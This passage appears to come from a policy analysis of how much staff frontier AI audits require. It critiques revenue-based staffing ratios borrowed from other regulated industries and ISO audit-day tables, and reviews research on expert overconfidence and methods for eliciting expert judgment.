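The numbers at the bottom of the table are tiny because private firms do most of the auditing in those industries. The two people listed for company accounts handle appointments and budget approval for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms. The count excludes the board's own inspectors and the accountants who audit the companies. The ratios therefore depend on how a government divides the work as well as on how much auditing an industry needs. Even the FAA's count includes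 people who oversee private organisations that do work the agency has delegated.

### The staff counts

The agencies' documents usually give the staff of a whole division, so Stein and colleagues had to guess what share of them audit. They usually assumed that a division spreads its people evenly over the tasks it lists. The FAA's Flight Standards division has 5,140 people and three areas of responsibility, which puts 1,713 people in the area that includes audits. Enforcement is one of that area's five activities, and excluding it leaves 1,370 people. The Aircraft Certification division has 1,354 people and six tasks, two of which are audits, so it adds another 452.

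The estimate for AI would fall from 723 to about 500 if a fifth of the Flight Standards staff worked in the audit area, and rise to about 1,160 if three-fifths did. Flight Standards also oversees airlines and pilots, while the $63 billion covers only commercial aircraft, so the ratio is probably too high for aircraft certification alone.

Stein and colleagues estimated the power grid figure by dividing 254 people evenly among three goals, then dividing one goal's share evenly among four tasks, then halving the result because half of one task seemed to be auditing. If the true share were twice as large at each step, the estimate would be eight times higher.

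The estimate for medical devices assumes that one office's share of the centre's staff matched its share of the leadership posts, 64%. The staff total comes from a 2018 document and the revenue is a forecast for 2024, so the ratio of 6.5 is too low if the centre grew between those years.

### The nuclear figure

The nuclear case gives the highest estimate and is the least reliable. Stein and colleagues count 36 people, with 12 for each of three duties at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Dividing 36 people by $0.36 billion gives 100 people per billion dollars, but they report 66.67, which is the ratio for 24 people. The reported ratio may be left over from a draft that counted only two duties.

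Two of the three duties also have little to do with cybersecurity. One is the fitness-for-duty programme, which covers matters such as drug use among plant workers, and the other is inspections in which armed teams stage mock attacks. Counting only the 12 people on the cybersecurity programme gives 33 per billion, or 833 people for AI.

The revenue figure causes a larger error. The $0.36 billion is what Stein and colleagues estimate the US spends on cybersecurity for nuclear plants, whereas the $25 billion for AI is the size of the whole industry. There are two ways to make the comparison consistent:

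- Multiply the nuclear ratio by what AI developers spend on security. If they spent $0.5 billion, 100 people per billion would give 50 auditors.
- Divide the nuclear staff by the plants' sales of electricity. If the plants sold $30 billion a year, the ratio would be 1.2 per billion, or 30 auditors for AI.

The spending and sales figures here are only examples, but either correction could bring the highest estimate in the table down to a few dozen people. The power grid estimate has the same problem, because its $0.81 billion is also cybersecurity spending.

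Aviation and medical devices are the only cases where the public body does much of the auditing itself and the revenue is of a comparable kind. Their results, 723 and 163, support an estimate of "hundreds", but two cases are not much evidence, and one result is more than four times the other.

### What happens when revenue changes

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the AI industry doesn't necessarily correlate with the demand for audits, and note that the industry is growing. In the next table, only the first revenue figure is an estimate. The others are round numbers that show how the answer changes when only revenue changes.

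| US revenue of the AI industry | Medical-device ratio | Aviation ratio | Nuclear ratio as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion (2024) | 163 | 723 | 1,667 |
| $50 billion | 327 | 1,446 | 3,333 |
| $100 billion | 654 | 2,892 | 6,667 |
| $200 billion | 1,308 | 5,784 | 13,333 |

At $100 billion in revenue, the aviation ratio implies thousands of auditors rather than hundreds, but the audit work may not have grown at all. A developer that sells the same model to four times as many customers earns more, but a weapons specialist still has only one model to test. Monitoring how people use the model might take more effort. A developer that gives its model away creates audit work without adding revenue.

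Multiplying by revenue also rules out economies of scale. A small regulator still needs a testing laboratory, lawyers and at least one specialist in each subject. Suppose staff grew with the square root of revenue instead, so that an industry four times as large needed twice the auditors. The estimates for AI would then be:

| Comparison | Staff in proportion to revenue | Staff in proportion to its square root |
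|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity (from the inputs) | 2,500 | 300 |
| Aviation | 723 | 1,148 |
| Medical devices | 163 | 444 |

With the square root, the nuclear estimate drops from the highest to the lowest, because the original method multiplies a 36-person count by 69. No particular evidence supports using the square root. But if a reasonable change to the formula can reverse the order of the results, a planner shouldn't read much into the differences between them.

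A count of developers would be a better basis than revenue. Stein and colleagues assumed six firms when they estimated market concentration. Split among six developers, the medical-device figure of 163 auditors comes to about 27 each, or 326 person-months a year. At the worksheet's estimate of 54 to 456 person-months for a full audit, that is enough for between two-thirds of an audit and six audits per developer each year. The aviation figure allows 3 to 27 audits. The lower end of the medical-device range would not cover a developer that releases two major models a year.

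### Standards that set audit days

Certification bodies check whether a company's management system, meaning its procedures for handling something like information security, meets a published standard. They estimate how much time to spend using rules in other standards. In ISO/IEC 27006-1, which covers information security, the annex on audit time is mandatory and the annex on calculation methods is guidance (ISO, 2024). ISO/IEC 42006, which covers AI management systems, also has an annex on audit time and another with worked examples, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

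The starting point is the number of people whose work falls within the system. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide by an audit firm, gives auditor days that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. These are some of its rows:

| People working on AI | Producer | Developer or provider | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

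A producer is responsible for an AI product's full life cycle, from design to deployment. The headcount includes contractors, and people who spend only part of their time on AI count for that part. A company that has more than one role and the equivalent of 150 full-time people working on AI would get 17.5 auditor days, or about 0.8 person-months.

The certifier must then consider factors specific to the company, including its complexity, the risks of its products, the work it outsources, the number of its sites and the results of earlier audits. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces these factors from the general standard for certifiers.

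Certification auditors examine policies and procedures, so their days are comparable only to the governance part of a frontier audit. The worksheet gives 10 to 30 working days for that part if tasks that look like the developer's own are excluded, and up to 8.8 person-months if they are included. The 17.5 days for 150 people fall within the smaller range, but many frontier developers employ far more people than that. In Sensiba's table, each doubling of headcount adds about 23% to the days. If that pattern continued well past the last row, auditing a developer with 3,000 people working on AI would take about 43 days, or two person-months. That seems plausible for reading the documents and interviewing staff, and would be a small fraction of the time needed to test a model.

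The AI table may not be based on any experience of AI audits, though. European Accreditation (2024), which answers questions from certifiers, gives an example in which an information-security audit takes 13 days for an organisation with 150 people and 10 days for one with 50. Sensiba gives the same figures for AI producers of those sizes. The drafters of the AI standard probably copied the information-security schedule, so the AI table's numbers are a convention and don't independently confirm the worksheet.

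In the same example, the audit time depends heavily on what counts as one audit. The 150 people work at three sites of 50. Treating them as one organisation gives 13 days, while calculating each site separately gives 30. The questioner found this hard to reconcile with the general rules for companies with several sites. European Accreditation replied that ISO/IEC 27006-1 applies.

Another rule lets the certifier count a large group of people doing identical work as the square root of their number, if the risk of the work allows. European Accreditation's *Question 48.6 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* gives the example of 49 technicians who count as 7. If the other 95 people in a company of 144 all had different jobs, the company would count as 102 people. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2024) lists the rule among the changes in the 2024 edition. The rule makes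 sense for a help desk, where an auditor learns little new from the 49th technician following the same procedure, but it would be harder to justify for a research team where everyone runs different experiments.

Some of the rules in NABCB's checklist would protect frontier auditors from short testing windows. METR's investigators had none of these protections at OpenAI. The total audit time must include writing the report and discussion within the audit team. Each failure to meet the standard adds time for evaluating the correction. The team can finish sooner by dividing the days among more people, but it can't reduce the total. The certifier must also record and justify the audit's length.

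A minimum length for frontier audits would need to specify whether specialists' time counts. Under the general standard, time spent by technical experts doesn't count towards the length of an audit. Audit times in the AI standard relate to the audit team and any technical experts on site, so they seem to include the experts' time. Biologists and hackers might do most of the testing in a frontier audit, so a rule that left them out would set a minimum for only a minor part of the work.

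### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI resembles aviation and nuclear power in having few firms. Stein and colleagues measure this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. They get 1,500 for nuclear power, 1,030 for aviation and 191 for medical equipment. They get 1,875 for AI by assuming two firms with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each. With so few developers, a public body could assign a permanent team to each. On this measure, aviation is a better comparison for AI than medical devices are, which favours the higher of the two usable estimates.

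It is less certain that the stakes are comparable. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on the elements of criticality and a few other factors, such as public attention to its risks. Nuclear cybersecurity averages 2.66, aviation 2.43, medical devices 2.29, credit ratings 1.5 and company accounts 1.43. They give AI a range of 1.7 to 2.86, from just above credit ratings to above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who believes the low end should compare AI with industries where 30 or fewer public staff do the work. The conclusion that AI needs hundreds of auditors therefore depends on how risky one judges AI to be, which the staffing figures don't measure.

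On-site inspection could work for frontier AI audits. Regulators in aviation, medical devices and nuclear power can demand information when they want it, and certifiers have to do some of their yearly checks on site. Frontier AI auditors still mostly negotiate for access. An FAA inspector doesn't spend weeks negotiating which records she can see, so staffing ratios from regulators with legal powers probably understate how many staff auditors without those powers need.

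Test methods are much less settled in AI than in aviation or food safety. Stein and colleagues found 338 published international standards for aviation and only 28 in development, so an inspector can often follow a written procedure. Brundage and colleagues note that food safety testing has more than a century of research behind it, and think AI needs a similar investment in far less time. Staff ratios that leave out test development are therefore better suited to mature industries than to AI.

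AI developers also differ in how often they release major updates. A management system certificate normally lasts three years, with a check in each of the first two years and a new audit in the third. A developer that released a major update every four months would release nine in that time. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of what changes fastest. A table of audit days could work for the periodic assessments, but the reviews would need a separate budget based on the number of releases.

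AI audits also lack a stable unit. Aircraft of the same type share a design, so regulators can approve the design and then check that the factory follows it. But an AI developer can change a model's tools, filters or permissions without changing its name. The worksheet scales effort with the number of models, the top-down method scales staff with revenue, and the certification standards scale audit days with headcount. If a developer gave an existing model access to the company's internal servers, the risk might rise sharply, but none of these measures would change.

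## How accurate are experts when they estimate effort?

Most of the worksheet's figures describe audits that nobody has carried out, so nobody can check them against results yet. In other fields, when researchers asked people to estimate ranges and compared these with the true values, the ranges were usually much too narrow.

An expert is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches the share of her answers that turn out right, so about eight of ten 80% intervals should contain the true value. If only seven do, that is weak evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated expert gets seven or fewer about 32% of the time. But she gets five or fewer only about 3% of the time, so a score of five suggests that her intervals are too narrow.

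Ten questions are too few to detect overconfidence reliably. An expert whose "80%" intervals contain the true value only half the time will still get six or more hits 38% of the time. With twenty questions and a pass mark of 13 hits, a well-calibrated expert still fails about 3% of the time, but the overconfident one passes only 13% of the time.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people to estimate facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Each person gave a low and a high value, with a stated level of confidence that the answer lay between them. The answers fell inside these ranges much less often than the stated confidence implied. This was partly because people set the widths inconsistently, but mostly because their ranges were too narrow for how much they knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they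 should have been.

Moore and Healy report in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that people's 90% confidence intervals contain the correct answer less than half the time, an error they call "overprecision."

Expertise doesn't reduce this overconfidence. In another paper titled *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at a Californian university to estimate ranges for facts about both the IT industry and the university. On the subject they knew best, people gave ranges with midpoints closer to the truth, but the ranges were also narrower, so they contained the right answer about as often. An expert's best guess is therefore more accurate than a novice's, but her 80% range is no more reliable.

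In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues found that people know they lack information but don't widen their estimates enough to allow for it. For example, an evaluator who has seen red-teaming take anywhere from 10 to 40 person-months might give that as her range for next year's models, even though she doesn't know whether they will resemble the ones she has tested.

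The way researchers ask for a range also affects how often it contains the true value. In one experiment, people's 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave both ends together, and 57% of the time when they answered a separate question about each end. The blog post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts first gave a realistic lower limit, upper limit and best guess, then rated their confidence in the range. Their 80% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time.

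### Estimates of software work

Software projects are a closer comparison with audits, because both involve estimating hours of skilled work. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken looked at more than 100 projects in six organisations. About 30% of the projects had ranges for individual activities, but only three had recorded the actual effort in a form comparable with the estimates. Most of the estimators therefore had no way to learn how accurate their ranges were.

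In the three usable projects, developers estimated the minimum and maximum effort for each activity and considered it very unlikely that the actual effort would fall outside this range. It fell within the range for only 33%, 44% and 21% of the activities. In 13 student projects, 90% intervals contained the actual effort 62% of the time on average. The students may have done better because they had been taught about overconfidence and because nobody expected them to be precise.

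But the professionals' estimates of total effort were off by only 15%, 6% and 13%, so the errors on individual activities must have largely cancelled out. A bottom-up total can be much more accurate than its parts if the list of activities is complete.

Jørgensen and colleagues also asked 20 professionals to estimate the effort for a project that their company had already finished but none of them knew about. The project had taken about 2,400 hours. Their best guesses ranged from 220 to 2,286 hours, and only two of the 20 gave a 90% interval that included the actual figure. One project can't show how often experts' intervals are right in general, since it might have gone unusually badly, but its leader reported no exceptional problems.

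Both intervals that included the true value came from managers who deal with contracts and customers. None of the software developers' intervals did, although the developers had divided the work into much more detailed tasks. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that detailed lists leave out activities that people implicitly include when they compare whole projects. The audit worksheet has the same weakness, because it divides an audit into tasks and omits the development of new tests.

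The confidence level that researchers ask for may also have little effect on how wide a range people give. In a third study, 105 students estimated the time for a programming task, with one group giving 50% intervals and three others giving 75%, 90% and 99% intervals. The median width was 0.8 times the best guess in the 50% group and 0.7 times in each of the others. If the 50% group's width was right, the 99% intervals should have been almost four times as wide as that. Stein and colleagues might have got similar ranges if they had asked for 50% intervals instead of 80%.

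Experts also have a reason to give narrow ranges. Jørgensen and colleagues showed 37 software professionals the estimates of two imaginary developers who both claimed 90% confidence. One gave narrow ranges that contained three of five actual values, and the other gave wide ranges that contained four. Thirty-five of the 37 said they would prefer the narrow estimates. An audit expert who answers "between 5 and 200 people" may be right but risks looking as if she doesn't know the field.

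### The planning fallacy

Estimates can also be too low on average. The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own task will finish sooner than similar tasks did. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish various tasks and then recorded when they did:

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
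|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Academic work planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other tasks planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| Computer tutorial lasting about an hour | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The thesis students also predicted how long they would take if everything went as badly as it could. Their average answer was 48.6 days, a week less than they actually took. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters after the survey, so the real average delay was longer.

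Students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77), so the predictions were still informative. A planner could likewise use experts' judgment to identify the largest audit tasks without relying on their estimates of the effort involved.

These results are about finishing dates, though, and are weak evidence about the amount of work. The tutorial needed only an hour of work but took students almost seven days to finish, because they had other things to do and a week or two before the deadline. So the finding that theses took 1.6 times as long as predicted doesn't justify multiplying the worksheet's person-months by 1.6. The results are more relevant to an audit's elapsed time, which also depends on when people get round to each step.

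Deadlines had a strong effect on when students finished. Some of the academic work in the second row of the table had deadlines, which were 12.9 days away on average. Students expected to finish this work in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Auditors with a fixed release date might also finish just before it, whatever they predicted, and leave out the tests they didn't have time for.

### What a range of 10 to 100 might really mean

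Suppose the worksheet's range of 10 to 100 person-months for each of the largest tasks has only a 50% chance of containing the true value. If the possible values follow a log-normal distribution, a real 80% interval can be calculated as follows:

1. On a logarithmic scale with base 10, the range runs from 1 to 2. Its midpoint is 1.5, or about 32 person-months, and it extends 0.5 on each side.
2. The middle 50% of a normal distribution extends 0.674 standard deviations on each side. The standard deviation is therefore 0.5 ÷ 0.674, or 0.74.
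3. The middle 80% extends 1.282 standard deviations on each side, or 0.95.
4. The 80% interval runs from 10^0.55 to 10^2.45, or about 3.5 to 280 person-months.

The next table repeats the calculation for other hit rates. The 68% hit rate comes from the experts who rated their confidence last, and the 39% is the hit rate for an interval 40% as wide as it should be.

| Chance that 10–100 contains the true value | Real 80% interval | Median | Mean |
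|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10–100 | 32 | 47 |
| 68% | 7–140 | 32 | 62 |
| 50% | 3.5–280 | 32 | 136 |
| 39% | 1.8–560 | 32 | 390 |

The mean is much more sensitive to overconfidence than the median. For the four largest tasks together, the mean rises from 189 person-months to about 540 if the ranges contain the actual effort only half the time. Much of that increase comes from very large overruns. Each task then has a 2% chance of taking more than 1,000 person-months, but an auditor would run out of money long before that, so a planner should cap the possible overruns before using the mean.

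The worksheet's widest ranges may include the actual value more than 50% of the time. Jørgensen and colleagues divided each range's width by its best guess, and the average for the three industrial projects was 0.5. One of those projects averaged 0.35 and would have needed about 3.0 to include 90% of its actual values. By the same measure, a range of 10 to 100 with a best guess of 32 has a width of 2.8, which is almost as wide as that project needed. It may be this wide because Stein and colleagues merged the ranges of several experts who disagreed. However, audits of new models are probably less predictable than ordinary software work, so they may need wider ranges.

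The worksheet's narrow ranges are more suspect. For example, its estimate of two to five people for a month of security testing has a width of about 0.95. If a range like that contains the actual effort only half the time, the 80% interval is 1.3 to 7.5 person-months.

### Are the audit estimates too high or too low?

Widening a range doesn't correct a wrong midpoint. The planning fallacy and the software experiment with the 2,400-hour project suggest that the audit estimates are too low. But in the three industrial projects, activities took less time than the estimated minimum slightly more often than they exceeded the maximum. Buehler and colleagues also found that people overestimated how long other people would take. An expert at an AI developer is estimating other people's work, unlike an expert at a nonprofit that performs audits.

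The experts also had a stake in the estimates. Evaluators might gain from high estimates, which justify larger budgets and more staff, while developers might gain from low ones, because a regulator that expects quick audits may not ask for long delays before a release.

Someone who wants governments to require audits also has a reason to understate the effort, to make audits look affordable. Buehler and colleagues mention a similar incentive in large construction projects, whose backers may deliberately give low figures to get political approval. A developer that opposes mandatory audits could instead exaggerate the effort to make them look impractical. Even if the individual answers were public and the developers' were lower, it would be unclear which group was closer to the truth. The audit estimates could therefore be too high or too low.

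### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can estimate well. Experts answer one set of questions about the quantities the researchers want to know and another set for calibration (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). The calibration questions come from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to them, but the researchers do or soon will.

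Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, documents how to score the answers. Adapted to 80% intervals, the method works like this:

1. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a median and a high value, with 10%, 50% and 90% chances that the true answer is lower. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities *p* = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1).
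2. After *N* questions, the researchers calculate *s*, the share of true answers that fell in each bin. The discrepancy is *I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*), which is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly.
3. The calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. It is approximately 1 − *F*(2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*)), where *F* is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Colson and Cooke call this score "statistical accuracy".
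4. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. For each question, the researchers choose a background range slightly wider than all the experts' answers and spread probability evenly over it, often on a log scale. If *rᵢ* is the share of this background in bin *i*, the score for the question is Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*), and the researchers average it over all questions.
5. An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff. The researchers choose the cutoff that gives the combined estimate the best score.
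6. The researchers scale the weights to add up to one and take the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

Suppose two experts answer ten questions about audit effort. For each question, both give a median estimate of about 32 person-days, and the background range is 1 to 1,000 person-days.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Range on each question | 10–100 | 20–50 |
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 5 |
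| Calibration score | 0.79 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.46 | 1.14 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.017 |
| Share of the weight, with no cutoff | 96% | 4% |

B's ranges are more than twice as informative, but only four of the ten contained the true answer. Calibration scores can vary by a factor of thousands while information scores vary only a little, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. With a cutoff of 0.05, B would get no weight.

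Averaging experts' distributions is different from averaging the ends of their ranges. If one expert says 10 to 20 person-months and another says 100 to 200, averaging the ends gives 55 to 110, most of which lies outside both ranges. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. Colson and Cooke report that averaging the ends produced badly calibrated estimates in 18 of 33 studies, at the 5% significance level. If Stein and colleagues merged the worksheet answers by averaging the ends, their ranges are probably too narrow.

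### Does weighting by performance work?

*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were well calibrated in 33 professional applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions.

When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, weighting the experts by performance gave a better combined score than weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that strong would be about 0.001. Performance weighting did better in 32 of the 33 studies when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, but that comparison favours performance weighting.

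How much performance weighting helps depends on whether a planner cares more about calibration or narrow estimates. On the held-out questions, its calibration score was about 75% of the score for equal weighting, but its information score was about double. Performance weighting did better overall because its estimates were narrower. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, because calibration scores within a panel typically vary by a factor of 10,000.

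*Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates* (Jørgensen, 2019) proposes a stricter rule, that software estimates should be as informative as possible while remaining calibrated. Under this rule, narrower ranges can't make up for worse calibration. A planner whose main fear is running out of auditors might prefer equal weights for the same reason.

Other researchers got weaker results. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, set the experts' weights using the remaining questions, and tested the combined estimate on the question he had removed. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

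Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have done equally well, so their combined estimate is 50%. If a tester removes one tail, the first expert has done better on the remaining tosses and gets four times the second expert's weight. The combined chance of tails drops to 32%, and the tester then scores that estimate on the removed tail. If the tester removes each of ten tosses in turn, the combined estimates give the actual results about 1% of the likelihood that a constant 50% estimate would.

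The coin example shows that the bias is real, but not how much of the difference between the results it explains. Eggstaff and colleagues tested every possible way of splitting the questions in 62 studies, rather than relying on removing single questions, and found a significant advantage for performance weighting. Colson and Cooke's own data include a study in which performance weights did worse at every split size, so the method can fail for a particular panel.

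All of these tests also use calibration questions both to rate the experts and to check those ratings, because researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about. The tests therefore can't show whether someone who estimates last year's audits well will also do well on audits of much more capable models.

### Starting from recorded effort

Reference-class forecasting begins with what similar projects actually took. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article from the Project Management Institute, describes a version by Kahneman and Lovallo in which the planner collects a sample of similar projects, finds how the quantity being estimated was distributed among them, and compares the new project with the sample. In a simpler version by Bent Flyvbjerg, the planner compares past projects' predicted and actual costs.

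Suppose an audit body has records of ten earlier audits. Dividing the actual effort by the estimate for each gives 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0. If its experts estimate 20 person-months for the next audit, multiplying by the median ratio of 1.4 gives 28. Eight of the ten ratios are 2.0 or less, so the body would need to budget 40 person-months to have roughly an 80% chance of covering the work. The experts' estimate still matters because it distinguishes a small audit from a large one.

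Few ratios of actual to planned effort are public for AI audits. The on-site work in METR's investigation at OpenAI grew from a planned 6 person-days to 18, a ratio of 3, but some of the extra time went into improving the result. A single ratio can't show how much the ratio varies between audits, and a planner who applied this one to every audit would be relying on an unusual case.

Choosing which past projects to compare with is difficult even with more records. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring what is special about the current one. This prevents people from explaining away every past delay. But a category such as "AI assessments" might include both a week of benchmarks and a year-long review of a company. The planner should first find past audits that match the current one in scope, access level and number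 of threats, and only then ignore reasons to expect this one to go faster.

Buehler and colleagues tested a simple form of this approach. Students who only recalled how early or late they had finished past assignments remained too optimistic about a new one. Other students also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen. Their predictions were unbiased, averaging 7.0 days against an actual average of 7.0. But individual predictions were still off by an average of 1.9 days, about the same as for students who had received no such help. The method is therefore more useful to a body planning fifty audits, where individual errors can partly cancel out, than to a developer planning one.

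### Which questions to ask AI auditors

Both methods need records of past effort. For the classical model, the experts must not already know the answers, so the published length of METR's visits to OpenAI would be a poor question. Evaluators, developers and security firms could supply unpublished figures without naming the client. Suitable questions might include:

| Question | Source of the answer |
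|---|---|
| How many staff hours did an evaluator spend testing one model for biological risks? | The evaluator's timesheets |
| How many working days passed between an access request and the first test? | Emails and access logs |
| What share of an assessment's hours went on writing and checking the report? | The evaluator's timesheets |
| How many of the planned tests were unfinished at the deadline? | The test plan and final report |
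| How many person-days did a penetration test of a cloud company take? | The security firm's invoices |
| How many hours will an engineer need to get an existing benchmark running on a newly released open model? | A timed trial |

The last question is useful because anyone can learn the answer within days and repeat the exercise with another model. Jørgensen and colleagues note that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people who bet on horses are among the few groups that avoid overconfidence. They all make many similar predictions and quickly learn the results.

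Feedback takes time to work, though. In one experiment, 12 software professionals gave 90% intervals for the effort spent on 30 completed maintenance tasks, and learned the actual effort after each estimate. Their intervals contained the actual effort 64% of the time for the first ten tasks, 70% for the next ten and 81% for the last ten, still short of 90%.

A test of only quick tasks could also mislead. Jørgensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to overestimate small software tasks and underestimate large ones. If the same is true of audits, an expert could overestimate week-long benchmarks and still underestimate a red-teaming project that takes 50 person-months. The questions should therefore include some large assessments, even though these have the fewest records.

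## What can a panel of eleven experts tell a planner?

The eleven answers that Stein and colleagues collected could be used to estimate what specialists in AI auditing believe about the work an audit takes, or to estimate the work itself. Sampling statistics, which pollsters use to generalize from a sample to a population, help with estimating beliefs, but they can't ensure that an estimate of the work is accurate. A researcher could ask every specialist in the world, learn exactly what the field believes, and still get a wrong figure.

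In the software experiment with the 2,400-hour project, all 20 professionals gave a best guess below the true value. Polling another 200 of their colleagues would have measured opinion at the company more precisely, but probably wouldn't have brought the estimate much closer to 2,400. Morgan gives an example from physics in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, slides that draw on his 2014 paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*. For more than two decades, the confidence intervals around the recommended values for the speed of light did not include the best value known today.

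A planner who treats the panel's median answer as roughly correct has to assume that the experts' errors cancel out. The planner can't test that assumption from the answers alone.

### The best case: a random sample

We assume for now that the eleven experts are a random sample of a large population of specialists, and that each gives a single number for a task. Half of all specialists would give a number below the population median, so each expert's answer has a 50% chance of being below it.

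The range from the third-lowest to the third-highest of eleven answers contains the population median about 93% of the time. It misses if two or fewer answers are below the median, which has a probability of (1 + 11 + 55)/2¹¹, or 3.3%, or if two or fewer are above it, which is equally likely. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, which is useful when a few answers may be ten times the others.

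| Range of the eleven answers | Chance that it contains the population median |
|---|---|
| Lowest to highest | 99.9% |
| Second lowest to second highest | 98.8% |
| Third lowest to third highest | 93.5% |
| Fourth lowest to fourth highest | 77.3% |

These odds are good for such a small sample, but they apply only to the median answer. The range from the panel's third-lowest to third-highest answer contains, on average, only half of the population's answers. If one specialist in ten holds a minority view, there is a 31% chance that none of the eleven panelists holds it.

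The odds also depend on how many people answered each question, which Stein and colleagues don't report. If only five experts gave a number for a task, a planner would have to use the full range, from the lowest estimate to the highest, to capture the median 94% of the time.

Comparisons between groups of experts are much less reliable. The panel had three people from AI developers, three from regulators, three from nonprofits and two from universities. With three answers, the range from lowest to highest has a 75% chance of containing the median for the wider group those experts came from. With two answers, the chance is 50%. Raising it above 90% for all four groups would take five people from each, or 20 in total.

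A clean gap between two groups, such as all three developers giving lower figures than all three nonprofits, can easily arise by chance. If two groups of three held the same range of views, a clean gap in one direction or the other would still occur 10% of the time. For a group of three and the group of two, the figure is 20%. The four groups form six pairs, so chance alone would produce an average of 0.9 clean gaps per task, or about 19 across the worksheet's 21 tasks, assuming that everyone answered every question and no two answers were the same. Even if developers and nonprofits held the same range of views, someone who compared them on every task would very likely find at least one clean gap.

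### Who received the worksheet and who answered it

Stein and colleagues chose the experts rather than sampling them at random, which isn't necessarily a fault. Morgan writes that most elicitations aim to learn the range of responsible judgments in a field, so organisers should include people from every major school of thought. Deliberate selection does this better than a random draw of eleven, which has a 31% chance of missing a view held by one specialist in ten. But the percentages in the table assume random sampling, so they don't apply to this panel, and readers have to judge it by how the organisers picked it.

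Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, describe a formal way to choose a panel. The organisers of a study on ultrafine air pollution searched the literature for everyone who had written at least two peer-reviewed papers on its health effects. They asked these researchers to nominate experts, then invited those with the most nominations, with a limit of one expert per organisation. Outsiders can check a procedure like this, but it doesn't guarantee good judgment. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that researchers have found no correlation between peer recommendations or credentials and the quality of people's judgments about uncertain facts. They advise organisers to look for variety in knowledge, age, experience and gender instead.

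Some of the people invited don't answer, and they may differ from those who do. The share who accept can also vary by region. *Impact of plain packaging of tobacco products on smoking* invited 15 experts from each of three regions, and 14 accepted in the UK, 12 in Australasia and only 7 in North America.

A planner who knows how many experts were invited can work out how far the missing answers could move the median. The next table shows the range in which the median of everyone invited could lie if eleven people answered and the others could have given any answer.

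| People invited | Answered | Where the median of all those invited must lie |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | At the sixth answer |
| 15 | 11 | Between the fourth and eighth answers |
| 21 | 11 | Between the lowest and highest answers |
| 30 | 11 | Anywhere |

When half or more of the people invited are missing, the answers alone no longer set any limit. This happened with the North American group in the tobacco study, and it could also have happened with the audit worksheet, since Stein and colleagues don't say how many people received it.

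The limits in the table are worst cases. The people who don't reply would rarely all have given high answers, or all low ones, unless they shared a reason for not replying. Knol and colleagues describe a study of genetically modified crops whose organisers struggled to recruit regulators, who were busy and felt uncomfortable criticising another agency's risk assessment. If the AI evaluators with the heaviest audits were too busy to fill in a worksheet, the answers would be too low.

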